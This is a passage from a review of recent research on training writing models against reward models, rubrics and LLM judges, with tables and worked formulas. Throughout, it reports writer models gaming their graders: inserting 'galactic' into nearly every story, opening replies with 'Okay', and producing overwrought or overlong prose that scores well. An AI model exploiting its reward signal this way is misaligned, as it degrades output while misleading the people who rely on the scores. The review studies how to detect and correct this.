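| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Quality mostly held up in the run with penalties, ending 1.6 points below its peak, compared with 4.1 points in the run without them. Some of the 1.6-point drop may be noise, because each peak is the highest of several measurements. The reward model scored the run without penalties 1.26 points higher, which implies that about 78% of people would prefer its stories. By the end of that run, almost all of the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

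GLM 5.2 described the faults that the writer model learned to avoid, and it was also the benchmark's judge. Baldo and colleagues repeated the evaluation with two other judges for the paper's other task, replying to people in counselling, and found the same pattern. They didn't repeat it for the stories.

When the model was trained without penalties, the share of its counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In one conversation, a woman said that talking with an old friend wasn't the same any more. The model trained without penalties wrote two paragraphs about her life before asking what kind of connection would suit her now. The model trained with penalties wrote two short sentences of sympathy and asked what she missed most.

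The researchers also tested whether a better reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. They took about 15,000 pairs of counselling replies from training, each with one good reply and one that triggered a penalty, and added them to the reward model's 30,000 original examples. Accuracy on a fixed test set rose only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a writer model against the new reward model, benchmark scores rose and then fell as before.

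Retraining seems to have left some old faults in place as well as allowing new ones, so this run may be only partly another case of one bias replacing another. According to the paper, the faults were mostly different from the old ones, but stacked questions and long restatements of what the person has just said appear on both published lists. Curt replies such as "Night." are new.

Both reward models were trained on human preferences, including those of clinical psychologists for the counselling task. But nobody asked psychologists or readers to rate the optimised text, so all the evidence that its quality held up comes from language models.

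### Rubrics anchored to expert writing

Researchers at Meta started from examples of good writing. In September 2026 one of them, Jason Weston, posted that they had "solved the AI slop problem", meaning fluent but poor machine-written text. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reported his claim and a Meta research blog, *Towards RL for Superhuman Text*, and said that the full technical report was still to come. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) published that fuller account on 30 October as part of a longer paper, *Aligning Autoresearch*. At least one result differs, as GPT-5.6 scores 7.9 out of 10 for writing Wikipedia sections in Novaknown's account of the blog and 8.9 in the paper.

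The researchers removed a section, such as the abstract or introduction, from a well-written computer-science paper and had a language model write a replacement of about the same length. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both to write the replacements and to compare them with the published sections. The judging model chose the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judge used rubrics generated by a standard prompt, the replacement scored higher every time.

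Part of the reason is that the rubrics listed claims, methods and results that the section should mention. A section that summarised the whole paper therefore scored well, while the published one lost marks for details left out on purpose. The medical rubrics described earlier similarly encouraged longer answers because they consisted mostly of things to include.

These percentages measure disagreement with an assumption, because nobody asked readers which section was better. Choosing well-written papers makes the assumption more plausible, but a capable model could still improve on some published abstracts, so the experiment can't show how many of the judges' choices were mistakes.

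To reverse the preference for machine-written sections, Li and colleagues optimised the prompt that generates the rubrics. In each round, a language model received the current prompt, the average gap between human and machine scores, and the cases where the machine-written section had won. It then proposed a revision meant to widen the gap in favour of the human text. They optimised the prompt on sections from eight papers and tested it on five others. Over seven rounds, the gap on the test papers went from −4.2 points to a peak of +2.76.

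The average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the machine-written ones, so about three quarters of the change came from marking machine text down. A rubric could do that by penalising one model's habits without judging quality any better. However, the new rubrics reward sensible qualities such as economy and a clear focus. They also favoured human authors over GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on the best-written papers but only 0.37 on the worst, so they probably measure more than authorship.

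The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B against the rubrics, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. After one round, they wrote a second rubric prompt to target the remaining faults and trained again. They reserved a third prompt for evaluation. The table gives scores from a different judge, GPT-5.6, scaled so that the human originals score 10.

| Writer of the section | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Rubric 3 |
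|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round raised the score on rubric 1 by 2.9 points and lowered it on rubric 2 by 3.4. The researchers designed rubric 2 to catch that model's faults, which partly explains the low score. But the untrained model had scored 10.4, so the model must have acquired many of those faults during training. The second round only returned that score to its starting level. Rubric 2 also scores eight of the ten writer models in the test higher than the human originals, so a rubric that separates experts from one model may not separate them from others.

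In a story-writing version of the experiment, the rubric score did not reflect a large change in style. The average sentence grew from 13 words to 27 during training, yet the score rose from 2.8 to 8.2. Sentences in the human originals averaged 17 words. When the researchers added a reward that measures stylistic features such as sentence length directly, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. On Wikipedia sections, the method raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, which the researchers attribute partly to a weak judge.

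The evidence from human readers consists of 38 blind comparisons between the trained and untrained Qwen models. The researchers preferred the trained model 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on stories. Novaknown attributes the story judgements to "blind readers", but according to the paper the researchers made those too, so all 38 judgements come from people who worked on the method.

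Chance can't explain these results, since the 95% intervals start at about 65% and 75%. The choice of judges is a bigger problem. The judges were researchers assessing a section of their own paper, so they were well placed to spot errors, but they also knew which qualities the rubrics rewarded and could probably guess which version came from the trained model. The results support the claim that training improved this model, but they don't show how close its writing came to an expert's, because neither comparison included the human original.

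### Fresh feedback for a weak grader

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied how much expert feedback a weak grader needs to keep up with a changing writer model. Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and another copy of it graded them. An "expert" wrote detailed reviews of a sample of the stories and scored them out of 100, and the researchers used the reviews and scores to update the grader.

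The expert was a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, and no person rated any of the stories. In a second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment and Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed them. The researchers chose experts stronger than the writer models to imitate people supervising a model less skilled than they are.

One study first trained the story writer directly on the expert's scores, which rose by 39 points. It then measured how much of that gain could be recovered by training on each grader instead. A grader that raised the expert's score by 14 points, for instance, would recover 36% of the gain.

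| Grader for the stories | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% |
| New rubrics when the expert's score fell | Up to 35% |
| Fine-tuned on 3,000 reviews, then 1,500 more every 500 steps | About 80% |
| Fine-tuned on 20,000 reviews, then 10,000 more every 800 steps | 100% |

When the grader was never updated, the expert's score began to fall within a few hundred steps. New rubrics helped once and then had little effect. The researchers think that once the writer model has optimised against a grader, changing the prompt can no longer easily correct the grader. Fine-tuning the grader was much more effective. This fits Gao and colleagues' untested prediction that retraining a reward model during training would delay the decline, although the methods differ.

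Written feedback mattered more than scores. The researchers fine-tuned a grader on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in the last row. Each update restored the agreement between grader and expert, but they soon diverged again, and the expert's score started to fall within 200 steps. A grader trained on reviews alone did as well as one trained on the same amount of data with both reviews and scores.

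The paper also gives a rule for when a small training step should help. For each story, let a be the grader's score minus its average for that prompt, and let e be the same difference for the expert. The expert's average score then changes by roughly

η × average of (a × e),

where η depends on the size of the step. Suppose the grader's differences for four stories are +2, +1, −1 and −2, and the expert's are +1, +2, −2 and −1. The average product is 2, so training helps. If the writer model then finds a trick that the grader likes and the expert doesn't, the expert's differences might become −3, +2, 0 and +1. The average product is now −1.5, so the next step makes the stories worse. The rule is only approximate, and the expert's score sometimes fell even when grader and expert agreed on the whole.

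The lightest fine-tuning schedule used about 7,500 reviews, a twentieth of what direct training needed. Assuming 15 minutes per review, one human expert would need almost 1,900 hours to complete that many.

Even when trained directly on the expert's scores, the writer model eventually began to produce very similar outputs, and Ye and Benton stopped the training by hand. Recovering 100% of the gain therefore means reaching the expert model's score at that cut-off. They ran each method only once or twice, and readers might rank the resulting stories differently.

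### Reinforcement learning for long stories

Researchers can also build human judgements into a scorer before using it in training. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, with a professional screenwriter's choice for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared each pair in both orders and explained its verdicts. The researchers fine-tuned a reward model on the explanations for the roughly 1,400 pairs where Gemini agreed with the screenwriter both times. They then trained it further on the remaining pairs and on new ones for which several language models had given the same verdict.

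The finished reward model agreed with human judgements 68% of the time. The Alibaba researchers used it to train a 72-billion-parameter writer model, and report that its stories were better overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The pairs labelled by language models may be a weakness, because when models agree unanimously, they may share the same bias.

Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, did without a trained reward model. Their scorer was Gemini 3 Flash with a rubric in which six merits add up to 100 points and ten kinds of fault can subtract up to 151. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 prompts derived from published short stories. For each prompt, the model wrote five stories, and the researchers added the published one as a sixth example to learn from. The strength of its influence was

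α × (reward of the published story − average reward of the five) / standard deviation of the five,

where α rose from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. If the five stories average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10 and the published story scores 0.70, its influence at full strength is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The influence shrinks as the model's own stories catch up.

Adding the published stories to the training made only a small difference. On the training rubric, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the untrained model scored 18.5, a model trained without the stories scored 49.7, and POLARIS, which was trained with them, scored 52.1. The published stories scored 68.7. Each trained model's result comes from a single training run.

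The researchers had already corrected the scorer by hand. Models optimised for the rubric's merits wrote purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language. Very short stories scored too well because they had fewer sentences that could contain mistakes, so the researchers also reduced the reward for stories shorter than requested. A story half as long as requested kept about 71% of its reward.

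Two annotators then rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written them. The researchers derived preferences from the overall ratings, counting ties as half a win. POLARIS won 67.5% of comparisons with the untrained model (95% interval 55% to 80%) and 51.2% with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size (interval 41% to 61%). The published percentages are consistent with three models answering 20 prompts and both annotators rating every answer, which would give only 40 comparisons for each pair of models. Agreement between the annotators was modest (weighted kappa 0.36).

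Ratings by Gemini 3 Flash, the scorer used in training, showed larger differences than the annotators' ratings did. On 45 other prompts, its Elo ratings imply that POLARIS would beat the untrained model 87% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 68% of the time. The choice of prompts may explain some of the gap. Inconsistent human ratings also pull win rates towards 50%, so the scorer's ratings don't necessarily overstate the improvement.

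The annotators praised the voice and atmosphere of some POLARIS stories but found others overloaded with jargon or hard to follow. One annotator enjoyed a story about a hacker on a first date but complained of "logical incoherence throughout". The automatic judge gave the same story 15 out of 20 for coherence, though it did flag the prose as overwrought.

The study is therefore evidence that optimising against an LLM judge can improve text for readers, at least up to a point. Training lasted 160 steps, or about 6,400 generated stories, and scores on validation prompts were still rising when it stopped. Readers also liked Stiennon and colleagues' moderately optimised summaries, but much stronger optimisation made them worse. Rajendhran and colleagues expect longer training to bring further gains but haven't tested whether readers would agree.

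### Whether people judged text from late in training

| Approach | How far training went | Human ratings of optimised text |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving penalties | 200 steps, past the peak in quality | None |
| Expert-anchored rubrics | Two rounds for papers, one for stories | 38 comparisons, all by the researchers |
| Refreshed grader | Several updates, past the point where a fixed grader failed | None |
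| POLARIS | 160 steps, with scores still rising | 60 texts, rated by two annotators |

People judged the trained model in two of the four cases. The POLARIS annotators judged text from the end of a short run that showed no sign of decline. Meta's researchers compared their model only with its untrained version, so they couldn't tell whether an earlier checkpoint wrote better. In the two studies that trained well past a known decline, language models did all the judging.

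Baldo and colleagues could run a better test without any new training. Their benchmark already includes stories from the peak and the end of each run, which outside readers could compare. If readers preferred the peak stories in the run without penalties but saw no difference between peak and end stories in the run with penalties, that would be direct human evidence that the penalties had worked.
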